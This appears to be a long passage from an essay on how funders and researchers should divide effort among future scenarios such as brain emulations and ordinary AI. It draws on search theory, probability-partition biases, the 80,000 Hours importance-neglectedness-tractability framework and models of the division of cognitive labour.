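Sandberg's practical advice still holds. If the probabilities are very hard to learn, the funder should not try to learn them and should spread effort evenly. If learning them is possible but costly, a fair part of the budget may be worth spending on it, and if it is easy, a small part is enough. His warning not to expect an enormous improvement applies in the first two cases, but in the third, a 40% gain from 1% of the budget is substantial.

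Under square-root returns, spending a tenth of the budget on learning about the probabilities reduces the value of the remaining work by only about 5%, though the loss grows faster as more is spent. Perfect knowledge of the probabilities would be worth up to 24% of the budget with two scenarios and up to 49% with a hundred. It is worth more with a hundred because the funder can then neglect more unlikely scenarios.

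Knowing which scenario will happen is worth far more than knowing the probabilities. Howard proves that perfect foresight about an event is always worth at least as much as learning its definitive probability. In the hundred-scenario model, dividing the whole budget in the best way yields an average value of 0.141. A funder who kept back 5% of the budget until the true scenario was obvious, then spent it on that scenario, would get 0.224 from that part alone. This only helps if there is still time to do the work, which is why early warning signs are valuable. A funder might reasonably pay for a study of how to tell the approach of ems from that of ordinary AI before paying for another estimate of the odds.

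### Looking at a long shot first

A funder can also be unsure how much there is to learn about a scenario. A cheap pilot study can reveal this, and the best order for such studies can be surprising. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considers an organisation choosing between two ways to make the same product. It can develop either or both, but will use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
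|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Saving | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

With interest at 10% per period, the best plan starts with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher expected saving. The plan's expected value is 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the organisation never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with alpha is less useful because if it saves only 55, the organisation will want to try omega anyway.

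Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price, which is the size of a guaranteed reward that would make a person indifferent between taking it and paying to investigate the option. The searcher should investigate the option with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation prices of all the options that remain. Omega's reservation price is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. When an option pays R with probability p and nothing otherwise, costs c to investigate, and involves no delay, its reservation price is

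z = R − c/p.

The searcher can always walk away from bad outcomes, so they don't affect the order in which the options should be tried. If two options have the same expected net gain, the one with the smaller chance of success should come first. The long shot needs a correspondingly larger payoff, however, because the likelier option should come first when the rewards and costs are the same.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work that followed Weitzman's paper, explains a similar example in terms of what the searcher learns. A searcher who opens the apparently better box first should then open the other one whatever they find, so the first result doesn't help them decide what to do next.

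Suppose a foundation can fund one large research programme. A programme on ordinary AI would be worth 10. A programme on an obscure scenario has a 10% chance of being worth 40, because the scenario might turn out to be unusually important and easy to study, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is only 4, so the foundation should not fund it without a pilot study. But if a pilot would reveal the programme's worth at a cost of 1, running it and then choosing the better programme has an expected value of 12 after subtracting that cost. The foundation should therefore run the pilot, even though it will drop the scenario afterwards nine times out of ten. At a cost of 3, the pilot would break even.

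Here the foundation can fund the programme on ordinary AI without first running a pilot of it. Weitzman's rule doesn't allow this. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that letting a searcher accept an option uninspected can change both the order of inspection and when to stop. The foundation saves the cost of a second pilot but risks finding out later that the programme is worth less than it thought.

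Weitzman's other assumptions also fit scenario research imperfectly. In his problem the searcher keeps only the best reward, whereas a funder can support work on many scenarios at once. He assumes that the rewards are unrelated, but evidence that ems are impossible makes every other scenario more likely. He thought it plausible that when rewards are related, a searcher should favour options that reveal something about the others. That could be a reason to study a scenario like ems, whose main assumptions scientists can test. His rule also fails if the searcher can investigate only some of the options. For example, an organisation with time to develop just one process should choose alpha.

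Weitzman's argument supports Sandberg's "quick dip" into many scenarios better than it supports an even division of the whole budget, because the value of a first look comes from being able to stop after it.

### What counts as an even division

An even division of effort depends on how finely the scenarios are split. Ems get half of the effort if ordinary AI counts as one scenario, and a tenth if it counts as nine. Sandberg's result for pure noise has the same weakness, because he treats all the scenarios on his list alike.

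We can count effort by defining a scenario as the range of futures that one body of work can serve, but this definition doesn't determine how likely each scenario is. Ordinary AI may need nine separate bodies of research, but that is no reason to think it nine times as likely as ems. Someone who corrects an estimate "towards equality" therefore needs a separate reason for the list of scenarios they use.

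Forecasters have the same problem. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards an even split across whichever events the question listed. It attributes this to people starting with equal probabilities for all the listed events and then adjusting too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis also showed it.

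The wording of a question alone can change the list of possibilities people consider. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) give the example that asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven. They repeated four experiments from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003). In one of the original experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40% when the question suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested the whole field of candidates.

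Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans online and mostly confirmed the effect on probability judgements, including the one about the job candidate, but the effects were weaker than in the original experiments. They found no consistent support for the experiment in which people chose between bets. So these experiments provide better evidence that lists affect the probabilities people state than that they affect people's choices.

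Other research suggests that lists do affect how people divide money. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reviews evidence that people, including managers who divide budgets among projects and divisions, sort options into groups and then lean towards an even division among the groups. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports the same tendency when people gave money to beneficiaries. A foundation with one programme for AI and another for "other futures" may therefore give the second more than it would if it had split AI into three programmes.

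Studying scenarios can also distort the probabilities people assign to them. Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but afterwards they thought every outcome was more likely, and the total was too high. In another session of his class for Edge (2015), Tetlock called a total above 100% a warning sign. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't fully correct the distortion. If the exercise adds 10 points to each of two scenarios at 90% and 10%, rescaling gives 83% and 17%, so the unlikely scenario is still 7 points higher than before.

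These biases all make stated probabilities too even, which weakens the case for evening them out further. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judged probability as a weighted mix of a person's real support for an event and an equal share for every event on the list. Suppose the equal share has a weight of 20%. If someone gives ems a 10% chance on a list of two events, the equal share accounts for all of it (20% of 50%), so the person has no real support for ems. On a list of ten, the same answer would reflect real support of 10%.

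A funder can estimate the size of the bias by asking the same question with two lists of different lengths. Suppose people give ems 20% on a list of two and 12% on a list of ten. Their answer falls by 8 points because the equal share falls by 40, from 50% to 10%, so the equal share must have a weight of 20% in their answers. Removing it leaves real support of 12.5%. The funder can then decide how far to trust that figure. If it is right, ems should get 12.5% of the effort under logarithmic returns and 2% under square-root returns. With the uncorrected 20%, they would have received 20% or 6%.

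## The effective altruist preference for neglected fields

A funder who has settled on probabilities still needs to know where everyone else's effort is going. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, consider this whenever they compare problems. On aleph.se, Sandberg remarked that their habit of looking for neglected fields rests on the same intuition as Hanson's argument. They have turned this habit into a formula that reveals an assumption about η.

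### The three-factor framework

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* describes an informal framework used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser. A problem is more promising if solving it would do a lot of good (importance, or scale), few people are working on it (neglectedness), and it is easy to make progress on (tractability, or solvability). According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

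The informal version invites double counting. Someone might mark a crowded problem down for being crowded, and then again for being hard to make progress on, when it is hard only because it is crowded. As *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) explains, the organisation replaced its qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources. The three factors can then be multiplied:

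The good done per extra person or dollar equals (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person or dollar).

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the marginal value, which is the good done by one extra person or dollar. Let W be the good done by solving the whole problem, x the effort already spent, and s(x) the share of the problem solved so far. For small increases in effort, importance is W, tractability is x·s′(x) and neglectedness is 1/x, so the product is W·s′(x).

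*Against neglectedness*, a critique from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that terms that cancel out of the formula are uninformative, and that the number of dragons in Westeros would serve as well as the percentage of the problem solved. This is correct as algebra, but splitting the formula into factors is still useful if people can estimate the factors more reliably than their product. The critique adds that the formula fails for a problem nobody works on, since any effort is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

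*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) defends the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness as an application of the chain rule from calculus, which holds for any returns curve. The formula therefore doesn't assume that returns diminish, but someone who scores tractability without considering how much effort a problem already gets does. If marginal value is proportional to x^(−η), where x is that existing effort, tractability is proportional to x^(1−η), which is constant only when η = 1. Anyone who gives two problems the same tractability and then favours the one with less effort, in proportion to 1/x, is assuming logarithmic returns. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely do diminish logarithmically. If they follow a square root instead, a problem with a hundred times as much effort is ten times as tractable, which cancels part of the neglected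 problem's advantage.

### Hanson's hundred to one

Suppose ordinary AI gets 100 times as much attention as ems, which was Hanson's minimum estimate. If the stakes are equal and work on both scenarios follows the same curve, the next researcher does more good by working on ems when ordinary AI is less than 100^η times as likely as ems. The last two rows of the table start with 100 people on ordinary AI and one on ems, and assume the ten-to-one odds at which Hanson's bet breaks even.

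| | η = 1/2 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose ems if ordinary AI is less likely than this many times | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Value of the next hour on ems, relative to ordinary AI | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Newcomers who should join ems before anyone joins ordinary AI | 0 | 9 | about 31 |

Hanson's advice to the next researcher therefore holds under logarithmic returns unless he is badly wrong about the odds. Under square-root returns, it holds only if ems are more likely than the bet required.

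The scores that 80,000 Hours uses, in which every two points stand for a factor of ten, lead to the same answer. Ems gain four points for neglectedness and lose two on scale, because they are a tenth as likely to matter, so they lead by two points if solvability is equal. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a lead of four points or more and treats three or fewer as a close call. The case for ems under logarithmic returns is therefore a close call by its standards. 80,000 Hours also doubts the largest differences its scores produce, of around 10,000 times, partly because a very high score may be a mistake and partly because work on an unpromising problem can prove useful in unexpected ways.

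None of this supports Hanson's withdrawn claim about total effort. The three factors give the value of one more person, whereas 80,000 Hours tells large groups to ask what the ideal allocation of people is and which way the present one should move. In the logarithmic column, the preference for ems ends once nine newcomers have brought the ratio of effort to ten to one, which is exactly proportional to probability. Only in the last column should newcomers keep joining ems until effort is more even than the odds, at about three to one.

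### What counts as effort

Most of the people counted in Hanson's hundredfold figure build ordinary AI or write about it. His complaint to AI Impacts was about a much smaller group, the people who think seriously about the future. A person deciding whether to analyse the consequences of ems needs to know how many others analyse consequences, and the ratio within that group could be very different from the hundredfold one.

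80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by people trying to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help solve it while working on something else. For example, few researchers work directly on preventing ageing, but most progress probably comes from the much larger field of biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers the solvability score to compensate, because people working on the problem indirectly will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

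Suppose 10,000 people build ordinary AI and 100 analyse its consequences, while 100 people develop brain scanning and modelling and 5 analyse a world of ems. Ordinary AI then has about 96 times as many people as ems if we count everyone, and 20 times as many if we count only analysts. If ordinary AI is ten times as likely as ems and returns are logarithmic, an hour of analysis is worth nearly ten times as much on ems by the first count, but only twice as much by the second. Under square-root returns, an hour is worth more than twice as much on ordinary AI by the second count.

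The right count is somewhere in between, because builders learn things that analysts need. If a builder answers one percent as many questions about consequences as an analyst does, the effective numbers are 200 and 6, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The percentage will vary by question. An engineer who tests a new system learns how it behaves, which is useful for analyzing accidents but nearly useless for analyzing pensions.

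Money complicates the count further. In the discussion under *Against neglectedness*, someone who had worked on the 80,000 Hours framework suggested measuring effective resources as

√funding × √talent,

so that more money can make an extra person more useful. Whether it does depends on η again. Under square-root returns, quadrupling a field's funding raises the value of one more person by 41%. Under logarithmic returns it makes no difference, and at η = 2 it halves that value. An analyst who believes in square-root returns should therefore be attracted by a field full of money and short of people.

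A crowded field can also contain neglected questions. Suppose 99 of the 100 people working on ordinary AI study half of the important questions about it, and one person studies the other half. Under logarithmic returns and ten-to-one odds, the next researcher does five times as much good in the neglected half of ordinary AI as on ems. Someone who knew only that AI was crowded and ems were not would wrongly choose ems. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria looks better than global health. Comparing all of ordinary AI with one narrow alternative is therefore biased against AI.

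### Why others stayed away

Diminishing returns *within* each field don't imply that the emptier of two fields is the better one to join. Under logarithmic returns, for example, the next person is equally useful on either scenario once effort is proportional to probability, however uneven the split. More generally, if everyone else had the newcomer's values and information and had chosen well, all the scenarios receiving effort would be equally good at the margin, and those receiving none would be the worst choices. The 10% scenario in the finite-stock example, which should get nothing from a small budget, is one of these.

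A defender of the framework can reply that it compares neglectedness only after allowing for scale and solvability, so a newcomer choosing between two scenarios that look equally likely, important and tractable should pick the one receiving less effort. This is right as long as other people don't know something the newcomer has missed. If, among scenarios that look equally good to the newcomer, those with a hundred times as much effort are in fact 100^b times as good on average, the advantage of the neglected scenario shrinks from 100^η to 100^(η−b). Here b measures how well other people's choices reflect merits the newcomer can't see.

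If other people chose at random, b is zero and the full advantage remains. If they chose perfectly and the newcomer can't see any of their reasons, b equals η and the advantage disappears. Even an intermediate value can undermine Hanson's advice. With logarithmic returns and b = 1/2, the advantage falls from a hundredfold to tenfold, so at ten-to-one odds the next researcher has no reason to prefer ems.

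Neglect of a scenario is stronger evidence against it when people have examined it and left. Suppose a scenario is equally likely to be fruitful or barren. Everyone who looks into a barren scenario gives up, while each person who looks into a fruitful one has a 20% chance of staying. If ten people have looked and none stayed, the chance that the scenario is fruitful drops from 50% to about 10%. If only two have looked and neither stayed, it drops to 39%, and if nobody has looked, it stays at 50%. A newcomer usually can't tell these cases apart, because people who drop a topic after a month rarely publish anything on it. A funder could make neglect much easier to interpret by publishing short notes on the scenarios it considered and rejected.

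80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but thinks society is far from efficient at doing good. *Against neglectedness* offers some support for this, though it argues for a different conclusion. It found that only 4 of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists would consider by far the most important problem in that area. If people choose this badly, b is small and neglect is weak evidence about merit. But people also choose badly *within* crowded fields, so a careful newcomer may find good openings there too.

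The safest reason for choosing a neglected problem is a difference in values. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about a thing X times as much as the average person should expect to have X times as much impact, by their own lights, by working on it. The argument holds for any η. If others have spread their effort until the next unit is worth the same to them everywhere, a unit of effort on the thing they undervalue is worth X times as much to someone who values it fully. A researcher who thinks copied minds would matter as much as people, when most funders give them a fifth of the weight, should therefore expect five times as much impact, by their own lights, from studying how ems would live. The case is much weaker if funders avoid ems because neuroscientists have told them that brain scanning will not work.

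### How much tractability varies

The rubrics that 80,000 Hours uses allow scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and solvability by four. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) argues that the range for solvability, or tractability, is too wide, and that the problems people seriously consider differ in tractability by a factor of about a hundred. If so, differences in tractability will rarely outweigh a very large difference in scale or neglectedness.

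Kwa starts with a typical problem, for which doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such opportunities are rare among problems that are also big and neglected. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for even a 10% chance of a solution. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, he would expect a better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

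*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) helps to explain the range. It derives a formula close to the three-factor product, which gives tractability a mathematical meaning. In this model, the wider the range of possible costs, the less each doubling of resources adds to the chance of success. Kwa's typical 10% corresponds to a cost range of three orders of magnitude. A figure of 1% would require a range of thirty, which is hard to believe of any problem. A 90% chance that no solution exists is a more plausible explanation for such a low figure.

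Kwa allows for this, and for problems that nobody knows how to approach. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that people at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Some questions about ems may be similar, such as whether a copied mind would be conscious. An analyst can easily explain why the answer is important, but not how to start looking for it.

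When a commenter asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion, he replied that he does assume tractability changes little with neglectedness, and derives the range from that. This is a strong assumption, because if returns follow a square root and effort differs by a factor of a million between two otherwise similar problems, their tractability differs by a factor of a thousand. Kwa supports logarithmic returns by observing that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. If he means a percentage of the conjectures still open, the exponent is slightly above 1. For example, it would be 1.25 if they proved 1% a year and total effort grew by 4% a year.

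Another commenter thought the argument failed for problems with almost no resources, such as adapting to extreme heat. The commenter had investigated this problem for a prize competition and concluded that donors could not fund work on it because no organisations were doing any. So the most neglected problems could be less tractable than Kwa's range allows. Many ways of studying the future have the same difficulty. A foundation that wants to pay for research on an obscure scenario may find that no one has applied, and that the people who could do the work would have to leave secure jobs.

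Tractability may also seem to vary less than it does because people redefine problems as they make progress. Fewer than one in ten people are undernourished, as a commenter on Kwa's post pointed out, but people describe the remaining undernourishment as the whole problem rather than calling it 90% solved. The next step then looks like a larger share of the problem. Redefining a problem this way makes comparisons of tractability alone unreliable, but it doesn't change the three-factor product, because importance falls by the same factor as tractability rises.

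*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* notes that the factors are not independent, so an estimate made under uncertainty can be wrong if it multiplies their averages instead of averaging their product. Suppose a scenario is equally likely to have stakes of 100, with 1% of the problem solved by doubling the effort, or stakes of 1, with all of it solved. Doubling the effort is worth 1 in either case, but multiplying the average stakes of 50.5 by the average solvability of 50.5% gives about 25.5.

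### Fields that cost something to enter

A commenter under Kwa's post used the COVID-19 vaccine to show where logarithmic returns fail. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could noticeably raise the chance of success, but going from $1 million to $2 million could not, because even $2 million was far too little to distribute a vaccine to billions of people. Yet on a strict reading of the framework, the second million dollars should have been extraordinarily good value, because nobody had spent any money on a vaccine when the disease appeared.

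The commenter saw logarithmic returns as a default for people to use when they know little about a problem's structure and drop once they know more. This is a good defence of the default, and it fits the way Cotton-Barratt derived it from ignorance about difficulty. It also limits where the default should be used, because people usually know something about what a project requires. Early money can be worth more than the later stages suggest if it attracts further spending, but everyone expected much more than $2 million to go into COVID vaccines anyway.

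*Against neglectedness* describes a wider class of problems, such as eliminating a disease or developing a breakthrough technology, that yield hardly any benefit until the work is finished. It argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems because the work takes a fixed total number of hours, all equally necessary. This is correct if people know the total, but if they have no idea what it is, expected returns do diminish, as in Cotton-Barratt's model.

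Starting research takes effort even on an ordinary topic. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) discusses his research on the welfare of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He at first saw it as an advantage that seemingly nobody worked on these issues, but later realised it was also a disadvantage, because the first people in a field have to build its knowledge from scratch and probably also have to start an organisation in which every employee is a beginner. In *saulius's Quick takes*, he applies this to wild animal welfare, which he thinks is too neglected for people to have a huge impact right away. Farm animal campaigners already know which intermediate goals help farm animals, but nobody has worked out which ones would help wild animals.

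When every scenario needs preparation time, unlikely ones drop off a funder's list. Suppose three scenarios have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each needs ten weeks of preparation before it yields anything. After that, value grows with the square root of further effort. The table gives the best division in weeks, including preparation, with the figures for no preparation time in brackets.

| Budget | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (10%) |
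|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 50 (39) | 0 (10) | 0 (1) |
| 100 weeks | 74 (78) | 26 (20) | 0 (2) |
| 500 weeks | 378 (391) | 102 (98) | 20 (11) |

B should get nothing until the budget reaches 60 weeks, and C nothing until it reaches 480. At that point C should immediately get about 20 weeks, because a smaller amount would mostly go to preparation. The need for preparation therefore reduces the number of scenarios that get any time, but raises the share that goes to the less likely scenarios that still get some, as with B in the second row.

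Whether an individual should work on a neglected scenario or a crowded one then depends on how much time they have. Suppose 10,000 weeks of productive work have gone into a scenario with a 90% chance, and none into one with a 10% chance. Someone with ten weeks adds 0.045 to the expected value by working on the crowded scenario and nothing on the empty one. With twenty weeks, they add 0.09 on the crowded scenario or 0.32 on the empty one. A foundation that wants to start research on a neglected scenario should therefore prefer one long grant to several short ones, unless the people it funds can learn from each other's preparation.

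The three-factor product can in principle account for all this, since tractability can start near zero and rise as people finish the preparation. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* makes this point, but adds that people should consider the expected shape of the whole curve, not only the next step. Someone who always took the best next step would never begin on a scenario whose first ten weeks yield nothing.

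### Causes that gain from company

*Neglectedness is overrated*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025), argues that effective altruists wrongly avoid popular causes. Its example is the abolition of slavery, which succeeded through mass mobilisation and alliances, such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. Each new supporter of a political movement can make it more visible and harder to ignore, which attracts more supporters. The post suggests, as an admittedly over-generalised rule of thumb, that neglectedness is an advantage for donations and a disadvantage for political action.

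A commenter replied that effective altruists don't usually think extra effort on a popular cause is wasted. They think that time and money are limited, and that people should compare what they could do there with what they could do elsewhere. The commenter wanted reasons to believe that support from effective altruists would speed up a *particular* popular cause. This seems right, and the example of abolition doesn't provide such a reason, because it shows what the whole movement achieved, not what one more member added. 80,000 Hours still tells readers to look for big, neglected problems in its current guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*.

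Scenario research is closer to the donation case, because a second analyst of ems can learn something useful without many others joining in. Acting on the research is often closer to the political case. If a bill on the ownership of copied minds needs 51 votes out of 100, raising its support from 10 votes to 20 doesn't change the law, but one more vote passes the bill if it already has 50. A foundation could therefore sensibly pay for reports on many scenarios and then spend its whole lobbying budget on one or two of them.

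### When others will arrive later

Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right measure only if work not done now could never be done later. Someone will probably do it eventually, so a person who works on it today should count only the extra progress that exists at each future date because of them.

This can reverse the advice on ems. Suppose ordinary AI has 100 units of effort now and will have 200 by the time it arrives, while ems have 1 unit now but will have 50 by the time they arrive, because progress in brain scanning will give years of warning. The ratio of effort would fall from 100 to 1 today to 4 to 1 by the time either answer is needed. With logarithmic returns and ten-to-one odds in favor of ordinary AI, an hour of work today would be worth 2.5 times as much on ordinary AI as on ems. If ems instead arrived while still obscure, and work on ordinary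 AI grew tenfold, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1 and the case for working on ems would be stronger than the one Hanson made. 80,000 Hours has no general method for including future effort, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

Cotton-Barratt uses a medical example to show how the benefit of early work fades. If research effort grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total effort adds about 0.6 months. If a donor pays for a one-off 3% increase now, the total will have doubled after 23 years without the donor's help, so the donation will be only 1.5% of it and will add about 0.3 months. The effect keeps halving every 23 years.

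Early work on a question only brings its answer forward. Suppose a scenario is equally likely to arrive in any of the next hundred years, and a researcher answers a question about it in year 5 that someone else would have answered in year 20. The earlier answer helps only if the scenario arrives in the fifteen years between, which has a 15% chance. Answering a question that nobody else would have answered for a century is worth over six times as much, because the answer helps if the scenario arrives in any of the remaining 95 years. A newcomer to a neglected scenario should therefore consider how long each question would otherwise stay unanswered. An economist could do a valuable calculation of em wages in an afternoon, but if ems ever begin to look likely, the first economist to take an interest will repeat it within a day.

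Early work can have a more lasting effect if it changes what later researchers do. A report that persuades five able people to study ems ten years sooner adds fifty person-years of work, less whatever they would have achieved elsewhere. Early work can also show later researchers which questions lead nowhere, if the author publishes the failures. Some tasks are useful only if done early, such as recording how people live and work before the first ems arrive, so that later researchers have a baseline for comparison.

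## How researchers choose topics and how a group should divide itself

A newcomer can look at where others work and choose a different topic, but the others are choosing their topics too. Hanson observed that thinkers clump onto a few popular scenarios, and Sandberg concluded on aleph.se that they should cluster less on their favourites and explore as many scenarios as feasible. A likely or important scenario deserves many people, so crowding isn't always a mistake. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out when letting researchers choose freely produces more crowding than is best for the group.

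### Why everyone may back the same method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess the structure and build models. They agree that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure.

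In one version of the model, the chance that method i succeeds when n people use it is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. This is the finite-stock curve multiplied by a probability. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two. He admits that this is a substantial simplification for chemistry, but it suits scenarios, of which only one can happen.

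Suppose there are 20 chemists, X-rays have a limit of 60%, model-building has a limit of 30%, and k is 0.2.

| How the chemists choose | X-rays / models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the likelier method | 20 / 0 | 58.9% |
| Everyone competes for a prize | 15 / 5 | 76.0% |
| A planner assigns them | 12 / 8 | 78.5% |

Kitcher's formula for the best division is the same as Koopman's rule for naval searches. Here it assigns between three and four people to X-rays before assigning any to the other method, so the group should use both methods whenever it has more people than that.

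When all 20 chemists use X-rays, the last one adds only 0.24 percentage points to the group's chance of success. That chemist would add 5.4 points by building models instead. But a chemist who wants to have used the method that works will stay with X-rays, which have a 59% chance of succeeding, because one chemist building models alone has only a 5% chance. Knowing what everyone else is doing doesn't help if people care more about being on the successful side than about how much they add to the group's chance of success.

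Kitcher argues that a person working alone to find the truth should pursue the idea most likely to be true. Believing in one approach while working on another, as a chemist who believes in X-rays might still build models, makes sense only for someone who considers the rest of the group. His historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would require impossibly large forces, yet a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable by ordinary standards. We remember du Toit because the theory turned out to be right, so we can learn little from the example about how often such persistence succeeds. The argument for it is that a crowded field loses little when a few people work on something else.

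### Competing for credit

Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about a prize for whoever finds the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance of winning is their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all 20 on X-rays, each has a 2.9% chance, while the first to switch to building models would have a 5.4% chance. People keep switching until 15 use X-rays and 5 build models. By then, each has about a 3.8% chance. These selfish chemists achieve most of the improvement a planner could.

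The chemists stop three people short of the best division because of how they share the prize. If one more chemist switched to models, the group's chance of success would rise by 1.3 percentage points, but that chemist's own chance of winning would fall from 3.8% to 3.5%. A newcomer to a method takes some of their expected winnings from the people already using it, who also receive some of the benefit the newcomer adds.

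Kitcher also considers scientists who want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. Once each theory has enough people to give it a fair chance, these scientists divide themselves in proportion to the theories' probabilities. The supporters of the right theory share a fixed amount of glory, so if one theory is nine times as likely as another, the expected glory per person is equal when the likelier theory has nine times as many supporters.

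Futurists who wanted credit for studying the right future would behave in the same way. Their allocation exponent would be 1 whatever the returns to research, so competition for this credit spreads people too widely if η is below 1 and too little if η is above 1. But futurists get most of their rewards, such as readers, invitations and jobs, long before the future arrives. An audience that already discusses ordinary AI may be more willing to read a hundredth article about it than a first one about ems, in which case these rewards don't draw futurists to less crowded topics.

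Competition also fails when a method needs several people to have a good chance of success. In Kitcher's second version of the model, the chance of success rises slowly as people join, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose each method needs six people to reach its maximum chance, again 60% for X-rays and 30% for the other method. With all 20 chemists on X-rays, each has a 3% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched alone would have only 2.2%, so nobody switches, and the group's chance of success stays at 60% when it could be 90%. If two switched together, each would have 3.9%, and others could then improve their chances by following. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. He concludes that a certain amount of local autocracy can make a research community more flexible. Similarly, a foundation that hired three people together to study ems could start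 a field, while three separate offers made in different years might not.

### The priority rule and what people can see

In science, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, however close behind the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this priority rule as a way to divide researchers among programmes so that society benefits most. According to *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011), he compares it with a scheme called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Under either scheme, newcomers can expect less reward from a project that already has many people, so some choose the less crowded one. The priority rule sends more people than Marge does to the project with the higher potential, which Strevens considers closer to the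 best division.

A planner should lean further towards the stronger project than the separate contributions suggest, because a second success adds nothing. If X-rays succeed 60% of the time and models 30%, independently, then 60% of the model-builders' successes are redundant but only 30% of the X-ray group's are. This doesn't apply when the choice is between scenarios, because work useful in one future can't make work for a different future redundant. Paying people for what they add would then produce the best division directly, which is 12 and 8 in the example of the chemists. A funder could approximate this by paying more for the first good report on a scenario than for the tenth.

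Muldoon and Weisberg object that such models assume too much knowledge. The models require every scientist to know how many people work on each project and to agree on how the chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg tested both assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who choose between an easier and a harder project. They placed the scientists at random on a square 35 units wide, with opposite edges joined, and let each see only the choices of others within a certain distance.

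When the scientists could see everyone, more of them chose the harder project, which was right because it needed more people. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier one, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. At 12 units a scientist can still see more than a third of the others, so information doesn't have to be very limited to cause a poor division of effort. The scientists treat people they can't see as if they didn't exist, so the easier project always looks as if it could use more people.

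Disagreement about how easy the projects were did less harm. It put between 1% and 7% of the 500 scientists on the wrong project in the main test, and nearly 12% when the projects differed more. Large groups put too many people on the easier project, but in a group of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined disagreement with very short sight, the two errors partly cancelled out.

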